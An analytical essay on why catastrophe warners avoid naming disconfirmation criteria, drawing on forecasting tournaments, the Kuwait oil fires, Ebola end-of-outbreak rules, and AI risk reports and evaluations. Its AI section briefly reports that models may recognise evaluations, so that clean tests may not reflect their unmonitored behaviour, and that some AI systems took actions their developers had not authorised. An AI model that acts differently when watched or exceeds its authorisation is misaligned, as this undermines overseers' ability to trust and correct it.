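Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community, in which volunteers gave explicit probabilities for hundreds of well-defined questions. The organisers also invited well-known pundits, but more than 90% turned them down, and the few who were willing wanted complete anonymity. Some replied that they were not in the business of making predictions. Tetlock's impression was that others said they had no time and many never replied. Fear of being scored could explain this, but the responses don't prove that the pundits were afraid.

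Experts who make a definite forecast can still defend it after it fails, for example by saying that the predicted outcome almost happened. Tetlock describes an expert who predicted that the Soviet Union would survive, and later argued that it would have if the plotters of the 1991 coup had been less drunk. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that neither American liberals nor conservatives foresaw Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, yet virtually everyone felt afterwards that events had proved them right.

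Another defence is that the forecast was right but early. This can be an excuse, but it can also be true, as one of Tetlock's own cases shows. In 1992 a forecaster predicted that Russia and Ukraine would be at war by 1997, and that Russia would focus on Crimea and the eastern provinces and use oil and gas as a weapon. The forecast scored terribly over those five years, then more or less came true in 2014. If the forecaster had promised to withdraw the warning in 1997, keeping the promise would have meant giving up a largely correct view of the danger. Warners can therefore have a reason besides vanity for being reluctant to name a date.

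The size of L also depends on which mistake the audience remembers. American intelligence agencies took the blame for missing the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for overestimating Iraq's weapons programmes. Tetlock calls this "accountability ping pong", because the agencies learn mainly to avoid repeating their latest error. An agency risks more blame for withdrawing a warning if it has just missed a threat, and for keeping one up if it has just raised a false alarm.

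### When being answerable makes people defensive

Asking a warner for a criterion means asking them to answer for a judgement. Whether this improves the judgement depends partly on when they are asked. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous. Others expected to justify their views to another participant, whose politics were unknown, liberal or conservative. Half wrote down their thoughts before committing to a position, and half afterwards.

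The researchers scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A person who saw only one side of an issue scored 1, and a person who connected several sides scored higher.

| Audience the person expected to face | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
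| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who had not yet taken a position, and did not know what their audience thought, considered more objections to their own views. Those who had already taken one instead spent their effort on reasons why they were right. Taking a position did not cause this by itself, since people who expected no audience wrote equally complex thoughts whether they wrote them before or after taking a position. People who wrote their thoughts first were also tempted to please their audience, giving more liberal opinions if they expected a liberal one and more conservative opinions if they expected a conservative one.

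If warners behave the same way, critics would do better to ask for a criterion before the warning is public, because demanding one during a public argument will mostly produce a defence of the warning. But this conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. The differences were a fraction of a point on a seven-point scale, the participants were giving opinions on policy rather than on a hazard they had studied, and more complex thinking is not always more accurate.

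Later research is also mixed. Tetlock and Mellers's review for the US National Academies, *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cites studies in which accountability made people's probability estimates more accurate and made them take contrary evidence more seriously. In other studies it cites, accountability made people defensive and more committed to failing projects. The effect depends largely on whether an organisation judges its analysts by their reasoning or by whether they turned out to be right. Judging by results can be unfair to someone who warns of a danger, because people may act on the warning and prevent the harm. The Year 2000 computer bug is a much-debated example.

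Tetlock and Mellers also describe what they call the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence, in which an analyst who overestimated an enemy argues that underestimating the enemy would have been far worse. Anyone whose predicted catastrophe did not happen can argue the same. The argument can justify having taken precautions, but it is a poor excuse for stating a higher probability than one believed, since listeners could have weighed the consequences themselves if they had known the warner's real estimate.

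### The Kuwait oil fires

Carl Sagan's warning about burning oil wells shows how a specific prediction can later hurt the person who made it. Sagan, an astronomer and television presenter, was the best-known advocate of the nuclear winter theory. In 1983 he and his colleagues had argued that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would block sunlight and cool the Earth enough to cause famine. In the autumn of 1990, Iraq announced that it was prepared to set fire to all 363 productive oil wells in Kuwait, which it had occupied.

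The first wells burned on 22 January 1991. That day Sagan told ABC's Nightline that the net effects would be "very similar" to those of the Tambora eruption of 1815 (Discover, 1992). The eruption had made 1816 "the year without a summer", with failed harvests in North America and western Europe. Sagan thought the same was "in the cards" for South Asia, and perhaps for much of the northern hemisphere.

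The reasoning relied on self-lofting. Black soot absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, and the warm air rises and carries the soot higher. The higher the smoke climbs, the farther it travels before rain removes it. The main worry was that the smoke would disrupt the Asian monsoon. In summer the Tibetan plateau heats up, the air above it rises, and moist air from the ocean flows in to replace it and brings the rain. Smoke that cooled the plateau by even a couple of degrees might have stopped the monsoon, leaving hundreds of millions of people without a harvest.

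Sagan was more careful in print. Eight days after the broadcast, he wrote in the Los Angeles Times article *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991) that "we cannot be certain" of such cooling, but that the danger to food supplies was likely enough to affect war plans. He also explained that Tambora had produced more particles than the fires would, and had sent them higher. The article does not mention nuclear winter.

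Iraqi forces set the rest of the oil fields alight in February. The effects were severe near the fires, and Bahrain, 150 miles away, had its coldest May on record. But most of the smoke rose only about two miles, and none went much above four. It was about half as dark as scientists had expected, which weakened the self-lofting. Its particles also mixed with water, so rain probably washed them out sooner. Firefighters put out the last well on 6 November, although some early estimates had been three years. The monsoon did not fail. British and German teams had forecast local cooling and a normal monsoon, which was close to what happened.

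Richard Turco, an atmospheric scientist who had worked with Sagan on nuclear winter and shared his concern about Kuwait, partly blamed television. Sagan had spoken for about two minutes. Turco told Discover that in such an interview the contingencies get left out and "you get saddled with one prediction, and it's hard to back out." In the model, someone who states a modest probability with several conditions can still lose the full L, because the audience heard neither the probability nor the conditions.

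Some also held the failed prediction against the larger theory of nuclear winter. Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) reported that Sagan "got burned", and described the Los Angeles Times article as suggesting that the smoke could demonstrate nuclear winter. The smoke did not do so, though the newspaper added that this did not prove the theory wrong. A critic who had debated Sagan on Nightline went further in a piece for the Independent Institute, citing the Kuwait smoke while dismissing the whole hypothesis as politics in disguise. American Thinker's *Saddam Hussein's Climate Experiment* (2018) declared that the fires had "falsified" the 1983 scenario, just after quoting Sagan's later admission in *The Demon-Haunted World* that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and that "Asia was spared".

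Discover put the smoke from the fires at less than 1 percent of what a full-scale nuclear war would produce, and Turco called comparisons with nuclear winter "irrelevant". He was right on the main point. With so little smoke, a normal summer across the hemisphere was likely whether or not the theory was correct, so it should hardly have lowered anyone's belief in nuclear winter. But Turco had used the same methods, scaled down, to forecast the effects of the fires, so the pale smoke and weak self-lofting did count against the figures he had put into both calculations. Several researchers told Discover that those figures would need revising, though they expected the basic theory to stand.

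Sagan had not said what would prove him wrong, but this did not protect him. His critics chose a criterion for him, one much broader than he would have accepted. Before the fires spread, he could have said that he would withdraw the warning about the monsoon if aircraft found the smoke staying below four miles. He could have added that this finding would lower his confidence in nuclear winter only slightly, because a nuclear war would produce at least a hundred times as much smoke. A fair-minded reporter could have quoted this, though it might not have persuaded his opponents, who had ignored the caveats he published.

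It is also unclear how much of the damage to Sagan came from his wrong forecast about the Kuwait fires. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, the attacks on him began with his first article on the subject in 1983. The attackers were scientists who resented how he used his fame, and supporters of President Reagan's missile defence programme, which nuclear winter would have made pointless. Both groups had reasons to attack him before he made the Kuwait forecast. A less prominent scientist who made the same mistake would probably have lost less.

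### The comfort of an untestable belief

A warner who names a criterion puts their reputation at risk, and may also lose the pleasure of holding a belief that nobody can prove wrong. *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability* (Friesen, Campbell and Kay, 2015) describes four experiments on this, with 575 participants in all.

The first two studies looked at how strongly people hold beliefs when they think about testing them. The researchers told some highly religious participants that science would never test the existence of God, and told others that it might one day. The first group then reported stronger belief. Next, the researchers reminded some American adults that anyone could look up President Obama's record on matters such as job creation. These people gave less extreme opinions of his performance. In Friesen's summary, opponents softened their criticism, and supporters toned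 down their praise to a lesser extent.

In the other two experiments, the researchers threatened a belief and watched how people defended it. Some religious participants read that the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, removed society's need for God, while others read a passage without this criticism. Those who read the criticism put more weight on reasons that could not be tested against evidence, such as the claim that a moral life requires God, relative to reasons such as archaeological finds. In the last experiment, which Fradera (2015) describes in *When our beliefs are threatened by facts, we turn to unfalsifiable justifications*, supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage read data suggesting either that children of same-sex couples did well or that they did badly. Both sides treated the issue as a matter of evidence when the data favoured them, and more as a matter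 of opinion when the data did not.

A warner might similarly cite early signs of danger until one fails to appear, and then say that the case never depended on them. Comparing the reasons a warner gave before and after a disappointing result could show whether this happened. But the experiments give only weak grounds for expecting it. The participants were not experts judging a hazard in their own field, and the beliefs concerned religion and party politics, which matter to people for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. A risk expert also usually has colleagues who will notice a change of argument. Some people, though, have built a career or a circle of friends around a warning, and for them it may work more like a political identity. The same applies to people who have made a name by dismissing the warning.

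The experiments also can't show that a particular warner is seeking comfort, because someone who calls a danger untestable for comfort may use the same words as someone who does so because no timely test exists. The Obama experiment is more useful here because it suggests that reminding people their claims could be checked can make those claims more moderate.

### How people judge a scientist who admits error

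Two studies from psychology suggest that people don't think much less of a scientist who admits to having been wrong, so L may be smaller than many experts fear. Both studies concern replication, in which researchers repeat an earlier experiment to see whether they get the same result.

For *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) recruited 281 published scientists, most of them psychologists. Each imagined that another laboratory had twice failed to replicate a finding and had published the failure. For some, the finding was one of their own that they were proud of, and for others, a prominent one by someone else. The original scientist then either wrote online that "it looks like I was wrong" or insisted that the effect was real. Participants answered 15 questions about the damage to that scientist's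 reputation on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more damage.

Scientists imagining their own failure expected more damage to their reputation (an average score of 2.87) than those judging someone else's failure did (2.24). The latter group gave a scientist who admitted the error 2.09 and one who refused 2.38. The gap was widest on questions about the original finding, such as whether the scientist had used questionable methods to get it (2.04 against 2.55). Admission made no reliable difference to social reputation, for example whether others would want to collaborate. Scientists expected that admitting an error would make others more suspicious of their other work, but those judging a colleague were slightly less suspicious if the colleague admitted it.

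People imagining their own failure were asked what "other scientists would" think, while those judging a colleague were asked what "I would" think. The gap between 2.87 and 2.24 could also mean, then, that scientists are right about how harsh their colleagues are but think they themselves are more lenient than they are. Fetterman and Sassenberg acknowledge that participants may have described how one ought to react. They also had no neutral condition, so they can't conclude that a failed replication does no harm, only that scientists seem to overestimate the harm.

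Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, used a much larger sample of 4,786 American adults. Participants read that "Researcher X" had published an interesting result, and rated X's ability, X's ethics and how likely the result was to be true. They rated all three again after each of eight possible sequels. The table shows how much X's ratings changed after four of these, in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings varied. A change of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

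| What happened after X published | Change in perceived ability | Change in perceived ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher replicated the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X failed to replicate it and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X failed to replicate it and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on to other questions without checking | −0.50 | −0.40 |

When X published a failure to replicate the result, participants' ratings of X's ability rose about as much as when someone else confirmed it, and their ratings of X's ethics rose more, even though they now thought the result less likely to be true. When another researcher reported the failure, X's ratings fell slightly to moderately, and fell further if X criticised the replication. They rose above their starting point if X agreed that the original result might be wrong, or ran a new study to find out why the results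 differed.

Smaller samples of 428 undergraduates and 313 psychology researchers gave similar answers, though the researchers were more forgiving of a scientist who simply moved on. The researchers also considered someone with boring but certain results a better scientist than someone with exciting but uncertain results, but thought the second was more likely to get and keep a job.

*The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* takes the drop after a failed replication as evidence that scientists' fears "may be well-founded". This fits the other results, because the failure does some harm but a good response can more than make up for it. Ebersole and colleagues give the example of the psychologist Matthew Vess. Two colleagues twice failed to replicate his finding, and when the journal invited him to reply, he declined, called their interpretation fair, and supported the decision to publish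 it. Ebersole and colleagues find it hard to imagine that this harmed him.

### What a warner can take from these studies

A warner who names a criterion and then announces that it has been met is acting much like a researcher who publishes their own failed replication. If people react to both in the same way, L is smaller than warners suppose. With G at 2 and K at 1, the threshold for q is 0.25 if L is 10 and 0.43 if L is 5. A warner who puts q at 0.3 would therefore stay silent if they believed L was 10, but would name a criterion if they knew it was 5. Overestimating the damage can be enough to keep a warner quiet.

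However, people may be less forgiving of a withdrawn warning than of a failed experiment. A failed psychology experiment does the public almost no harm, whereas a warning may have led people to spend money on precautions or suffer from them. Ebersole and colleagues also say that they did not test what happens when rival camps defend and attack a finding, which was Sagan's situation. Fetterman and Sassenberg describe some experiments from the 1970s in which onlookers thought less of a person who admitted being wrong in a brief argument, although the person who had won the argument thought more of them. Most of a public warner's audience are onlookers. But the people in those experiments gave way very easily, and a warner who withdrew on a condition stated months earlier might not look weak in the same way.

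The studies are also reassuring about only part of q, because they show how people react when a scientist admits a real mistake. A warner who believes that somebody has wrongly declared the criterion met cannot honestly admit error and has to dispute the declaration. Participants who knew nothing else about the case marked Researcher X down for criticising a failed replication. Ebersole and colleagues suggest that evidence of a conflict of interest on the other side might remove this penalty, but did not test this. For the warner who was 90% sure, mistaken declarations made up 0.18 of the 0.26, so that warner has more reason to fear having to argue in public that the criterion has not been met than to fear being wrong.

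## Can a named sign of safety reassure people too early?

A warner who doesn't fear looking foolish may still refuse to name a criterion because they worry that people will then stop taking precautions while the hazard remains. Warners base a criterion on what is known at the time about the hazard's size, how it spreads and how to detect it. If the hazard then changes, events can still meet the criterion without showing that people are safe. Astronomers didn't have this worry about the asteroid 2024 YR4, because its path was the same in February as in January. But the hazards from viruses and AI can change, because viruses reach new populations and companies release new AI models every few months.

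### How much a clean record covers

Suppose engineers run a system n times without a failure and want to know how high its failure rate, p, could still be. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would produce n clean runs less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and they call the shortcut the rule of three.

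After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, but if people then use the system 100,000 times, that record is compatible with up to 1,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean trials, which would be hard to run if a single failure would be a catastrophe.

The bound also applies only to the same system under the same conditions. When the system changes, the old record loses much of its value, though a fairly short new test can restore some of it. Suppose engineers update the system, with a 10% chance of introducing a fault that makes it fail one time in 20. Running the old version another 3,000 times would reveal nothing about this fault, but 60 clean runs of the new version would cut the chance of the fault from 10% to about 0.5%.

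### Liberia's four declarations

Health officials need a rule for when to declare an Ebola outbreak over, so they can lift restrictions and send emergency staff home. The World Health Organization (WHO) waits 42 days from the last patient's second negative test or burial. The incubation period, the time between infection and symptoms, rarely exceeds 21 days. Doubling those 21 days allows for one infected person whom contact tracers missed. This is about as good as disconfirmation criteria get, because it has a number, a biological reason for the number, and a recognised body to apply it.

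On 9 May 2015 the WHO declared Liberia free of Ebola, after an epidemic that had killed more than 4,700 people there. Fifty-one days later, routine surveillance found the virus in the body of a 17-year-old. The WHO again declared the outbreak over on 3 September, but new cases appeared 78 days later. It made a third declaration in January 2016, and new cases again appeared after 78 days. The WHO made a fourth declaration in June 2016, which held.

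The weakness was that Ebola can survive for months in parts of the body that the immune system largely leaves alone, such as the testes and the eyes. A person who has recovered can therefore infect someone long after any incubation period has passed. Doctors suspected this before the first declaration. Liberia's last known patient that spring had probably caught the virus from a partner who fell ill the previous September, and whose semen still contained its genetic material 199 days later. (The 2016 cases in Liberia came across the border from Guinea, where investigators traced the virus to another survivor.)

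The rule had worked before because earlier Ebola outbreaks left few survivors who could restart one. Until 2014 the largest had involved 425 cases. The West African epidemic left roughly 17,000 survivors. Each was still very unlikely to infect anyone, but with so many of them, new cases became likely. Between May 2015 and June 2016, the WHO made eight such declarations in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea. New cases followed five of them within three months.

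Researchers have since modelled how much confidence 42 days should give, leaving aside this kind of long persistence. Thompson, Morgan and Jalava (2019), in *Rigorous surveillance is necessary for high confidence in end-of-outbreak declarations*, found that officials can be 95% sure an outbreak is over after 42 days only if they detect at least 79% of cases. If they detect 40%, they need to wait 62 days to be equally sure. Djaafara and colleagues (2021), in *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak*, also considered 42 days too short. They proposed a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last known patient's symptoms began, then 90 days of enhanced surveillance before the official declaration.

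Waiting longer before declaring an Ebola outbreak over would help with missed cases, but it can't rule out new outbreaks from survivors who still carry the virus. The virus behind a 2021 outbreak in Guinea was so similar to the one from 2014–16 that it had probably lain dormant in somebody for about five years, which is longer than any government could keep emergency measures in place.

Still, the premature declarations did limited damage. Each new cluster in Liberia had fewer than ten confirmed cases, because laboratories and response teams were still working and looking for the disease. The WHO warned in its January 2016 declaration that more flare-ups were likely. The 42 days were decent evidence that the known chain of infections had ended, and officials who read them that way could lift restrictions while keeping the laboratories and response teams in place. The same declaration would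 have been far more dangerous in a country that took it as permission to close its laboratories.

### Warnings that come before the event

A run of good results can also make the warner look like a crank. In an essay read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor says that 100 mg might not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine, and the doctor then advises against a higher dose. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

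Scott Alexander concludes that these warnings were not failed predictions, because the doctor said only that the next dose might cause harm. Anyone who doesn't know when an event will happen, but warns of it early enough to be useful, will probably have to warn several times before it does.

We can test this with invented numbers. Suppose the doctor is 90% sure that the drug has a lethal dose below 2,000 mg, and thinks that dose is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The doctor also thinks there is a 10% chance that the drug is harmless throughout the range.

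| Highest dose survived | Belief that a lethal dose exists below 2,000 mg | Next dose | Chance that the next dose kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 100 mg | 0.05 |
| 100 mg | 0.90 | 250 mg | 0.07 |
| 250 mg | 0.89 | 500 mg | 0.13 |
| 500 mg | 0.87 | 1,000 mg | 0.29 |

After three warnings that seem to have been wrong, the doctor is almost as sure as before that the drug can kill. But the chance of dying from the next dose has risen about sixfold, mostly because the dose increases get bigger and partly because the range that could contain the lethal dose has narrowed. So the patient is most dismissive of the warning when it matters most. The patient is applying a clean record at 500 mg to a dose nobody has tried, a mistake the rule of three is meant to prevent.

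But suppose the doctor had put the chance of death at 50% each time. If that were right, the patient would have had a one in eight chance of surviving three doses, whereas survival is certain with a harmless drug. The odds in favor of the doctor's theory therefore fall from 9:1 to 9:8, which lowers its probability from 0.90 to 0.53. Those warnings were failed predictions in any ordinary sense. The two doctors differ in how likely they thought death was at each dose, and a patient who has heard only "it might not be safe" can't tell which doctor is speaking.

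Scott Alexander's rule is therefore a bit too generous, because a "maybe now" that doesn't come true should still count slightly against the warning. It should count much more once events have passed through most of the range where the warner expected trouble. If the patient survived 1,900 mg, the first doctor's belief would fall to 0.31. A doctor who then claimed that the lethal dose must be below 4,000 mg would be proposing a new theory, and would need a reason for it other than the failure of the old one.

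The example also assumes that a lethal dose exists. The doctor can be 90% sure of this beforehand because almost any substance is poisonous in large enough amounts. Applying the argument to AI requires equivalent background knowledge. A sceptic who thinks AI will never threaten humanity can accept all of the arithmetic above without changing their mind, because they disagree about the starting probability.

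### Safe because the models are weak

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, publishes assessments of the dangers they pose. One danger is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The company's previous rating was "very low", according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

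METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed that part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it came out without redactions.

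Suppose someone warning of catastrophe had said, "I will stop if independent evaluators agree that the risk is low." Independent evaluators did agree in October 2026. But their reason for agreeing weakens as models improve, and the companies are spending enormous sums to improve them.

Treating the risk as a product of three probabilities shows how quickly such a reassurance could fail. A catastrophe of this kind requires a misaligned model, a model capable of causing one, and safeguards that don't stop it. If the probabilities are 0.10, 0.01 and 0.50, each assuming the earlier conditions hold, the overall risk is 0.0005, or one in 2,000. If a more capable model raises the second probability to 0.50, the risk becomes 0.025, or one in 40, even though nobody has discovered anything new about alignment or safeguards. These figures are made up, but any assessment that depends mostly on the second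 probability can fail in the same way.

Evaluators are also finding it harder to tell when a model's capabilities are no longer limited. In June, METR (2026) gave a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried had solved, and the tasks were not hard enough to show the upper limit of its abilities. METR still judged it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, the results fitted the existing trend, and Anthropic had provided a small amount of extra information that METR also relied on. The judgement is reasonable, but this evidence is much less direct than a failed test.

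The August commentary also notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had become saturated, meaning models now score too high for the tests to show much about further improvement. By November, METR was reporting the same difficulty more generally, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities were getting harder to measure. Some companies' early warning thresholds depend on such measurements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

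Someone who warns of catastrophe and offers "the best models still fail our hardest tasks" as a sign of safety would need new tasks every few months. Otherwise, the sign would stop being useful at about the time people most needed it.

Anthropic also argues from its experience with earlier Claude models that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. This is some evidence, since the company trains successive models in similar ways, but it assumes that a new model will resemble the earlier ones. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale." It also says that models may recognise more often than the company believes that they are being evaluated. If so, even many trials without misbehaviour may not show how the current model acts when it doesn't think it is being tested.

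### Training compute as a sign of safety

Governments have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a rough guide to which models need attention. In 2023 a US executive order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but California adopted the same figure that year in its frontier model law. Neither government said that every smaller model was safe, but a cautious person in 2023 might well have offered "nobody is training above 10²⁶" as a sign that serious danger was some way off.

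Low compute would have been a poor sign of safety. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reported in December that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan was in a position to know, as Anthropic's chief science officer. He added that public estimates had usually been too high. Better algorithms had contributed more than compute to recent gains in what models can do, although compute remained perhaps the most important resource for research.

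A fixed limit on computing power becomes more permissive as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years 10²⁶ operations achieve what once took 8 × 10²⁶. Officials would have to lower a limit of 10²⁶ to 1.25 × 10²⁵ to keep it at the same level of ability.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) saw this as bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model needs less compute than people assumed, clusters too small to be monitored might soon be big enough to train something dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶. If so, compute would still be a rough guide to the largest models, but a criterion that treated everything below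 that threshold as reassuring would still be unsound.

Kaplan's figures also complicate Scott Alexander's argument, which he applies to AI. He imagines critics mocking people who worried about models trained with 10²³ operations, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵. Dose was the right thing to count in the drug example, but compute is a much worse measure of how dangerous a model is, because the same amount produces a more capable model each year. The harmlessness of a 10²⁵ model in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about a 10²⁵ model in 2026, and anyone who judges past warnings by compute alone will misjudge them.

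A newer proposal, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made in November 2026, might avoid part of the problem. He suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would promise not to pass each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss improves when algorithms improve, so it reflects progress that measuring compute would miss. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company could stay within a limit on loss and still produce a more capable model by improving its reinforcement learning. Other measurements would have to track that improvement, and Pachocki's proposal allows for them.

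### Does a changing hazard excuse every refusal?

Any hazard might change, so someone who warns of catastrophe could always cite that possibility to avoid saying what would prove them wrong. One way to prevent this is to ask how soon they expect the hazard to change.

Suppose a warner puts the danger from an AI system at 20%, and agrees that a good result on a certain test would bring this down to 1% for the system tested. They object that developers will soon change the system, and estimate a 10% chance each month of a change that would make the result worthless and put the danger back at 20%. A month after a good result, their estimate should be 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20, or about 3%. After six months it should be about 10%, and after a year about 15%. The warner could therefore attach an expiry date to the reassurance, but the chance of a later change can't justify leaving the estimate at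 20% today.

They could keep their estimate near 20% only if they believed that the system changes almost at once or that the test was uninformative. Either might be true, and a critic can check both more easily than the claim that "things may change".

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives the best reason to think that the risk could change quickly. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation of an incident at OpenAI, argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Nobody knows whether AI systems that help to build better AI systems will suddenly produce one capable of overpowering states. If that is right, people who warn of catastrophe have good grounds for rejecting any criterion meant to last for years. A risk that changes quickly also needs to be measured more often, and Cotra wants companies and outside investigators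 to publish far more evidence and make hypotheses about the risk testable.

In 2026, several incidents in which AI systems did things their developers had not authorised led some researchers and company leaders to call for slower development. Anyone who treats such incidents as a sign of trouble with future models must, by the rules of probability, also become at least slightly less concerned when they expected incidents and careful monitoring found none. They can't dismiss good behaviour because the next model will be different.

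People can lower their estimate of a danger without giving up their precautions. Russell Alexander's plan for swine flu would have kept the vaccine in storage, so officials could have reversed course, with some delay, if the virus had returned. Liberia could also reverse course in 2015 because its response teams were still there. People who warn of catastrophe have much more reason to hesitate if others would respond to good news by dissolving a monitoring body or abandoning a treaty that took ten years to negotiate. Even then, they can say what would lower their estimate and argue separately that the monitoring should continue.

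## Can opponents or interested parties exploit a stated criterion?

Ebola reappeared in Liberia after the country had met the WHO's 42-day rule, though nobody had tried to get around the rule. But people can also exploit a criterion on purpose. An opponent can quote it without its conditions and claim that events have met it. A company or government can change its behaviour just enough to satisfy the wording. Someone with a secret plan can hide the signs that a warner has promised to look for.

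Misquotation is the easiest of these because the opponent doesn't need any control over the hazard, or even a stated criterion. After 2011, a number from a paper on satellite temperatures became known as a test of climate models, although the scientists who published it had not proposed one.

### How 17 years became a test

For some years after 1998 the Earth's surface warmed more slowly, and critics of climate policy said global warming had stopped. Santer, Mears and colleagues (2011), in *Separating signal and noise in atmospheric temperature changes*, asked how many years of data scientists need to tell human-caused warming from natural ups and downs. They used satellite estimates of temperature in the lower troposphere, roughly the lowest seven kilometres of the atmosphere.

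Natural temperature swings are large over short periods. The tropical Pacific warms during an El Niño, heating the air around the world for a year or so, and cools during a La Niña. In one satellite record, 10-year trends ranged from −0.05 to +0.44°C per decade, depending on the starting month, while every 20-year trend was between 0.15 and 0.25°C per decade. Over longer periods the swings largely cancel out, making steady warming easier to see.

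Santer and colleagues compared the satellite trends with two sets of climate simulations. One set left out human influence, to find out how much warming could happen naturally. Over periods longer than 17 years, the average observed trend was bigger than 95% of the trends in these simulations, so natural variation was a poor explanation. The other set included human influence. About 10% of its ten-year trends were below zero, so a decade without warming is unremarkable even if the models are right.

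The 17-year figure comes from the simulations without human influence and is the minimum length of record in which human-caused warming should show up. How long a flat stretch must last before it counts against the models depends on how often the simulations with human influence produce one. Santer and colleagues also compared the observed trends with those simulations, and the observed trends were not unusually small over any period from 10 to 32 years. They reported that the models, on average, warmed faster than the satellite data over every length of period, but they did not say how many flat years would make them give up the models.

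Their laboratory's press release, *Separating signal and noise in climate warming* (2011), gave the 17-year minimum right after explaining that models can simulate "hiatus periods" of 10 to 12 years. A reader could easily infer that a 17-year hiatus would refute the models.

Christopher Monckton, a British viscount and climate sceptic, publicly drew that inference. The blog HotWhopper quoted a June 2013 article in which he described "Santer's 17-year test" as "if there is no warming for 17 years, the models are wrong." That December, in *Warmist Are Still Wrong No Global Warming for 17 years 3 months*, Monckton announced that the satellite record from Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), a Californian research company, showed no warming from November 1996 to October 2013. He called it the first record to show the full 17 years "specified by Ben Santer as showing the models got it wrong."

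Monckton had treated the minimum time needed to detect warming as the longest period without warming that could occur before the models were proved wrong. He was more careful elsewhere in the same article, accepting that carbon dioxide causes some warming, that warming would probably return, and that a strong El Niño could end the pause.

### What 17 flat years were worth

A flat stretch can still be evidence against the models, despite the misquotation. As an example with invented numbers, say a flat or falling 17-year trend would occur 5% of the time if the models were right and 50% of the time if there were no underlying warming. If someone chose the dates and the temperature record in advance and then found such a trend, the likelihood ratio would be 0.05 / 0.50, or 0.1, which would be strong evidence against the models.

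But someone who can try many starting dates and five temperature records might find a flat stretch 40% of the time even if the models were right, and nearly always if they were wrong. The ratio of those two probabilities is about 0.4, which makes a flat stretch much weaker evidence against the models. Monckton seems to have searched this way. When November 2013 turned out cool, he moved the start of the flat stretch back from November to September 1996, which suggests he was looking for the longest one the data allowed.

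The stretch also began just before the very large El Niño of 1997–98, and a hot spell near the start of a period flattens its trend. Carl Mears, who helps produce the RSS record and was one of Santer's co-authors, complained about this in RSS's *The Recent Slowing in the Rise of Global Temperatures* (2014). He nevertheless had "not much doubt" that warming since the late 1990s had been slower than most models simulated. He expected several causes to explain the gap, including heat sinking into the Pacific, small volcanic eruptions, pollution from Chinese coal and a weak solar cycle.

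### A 15-year figure with conditions

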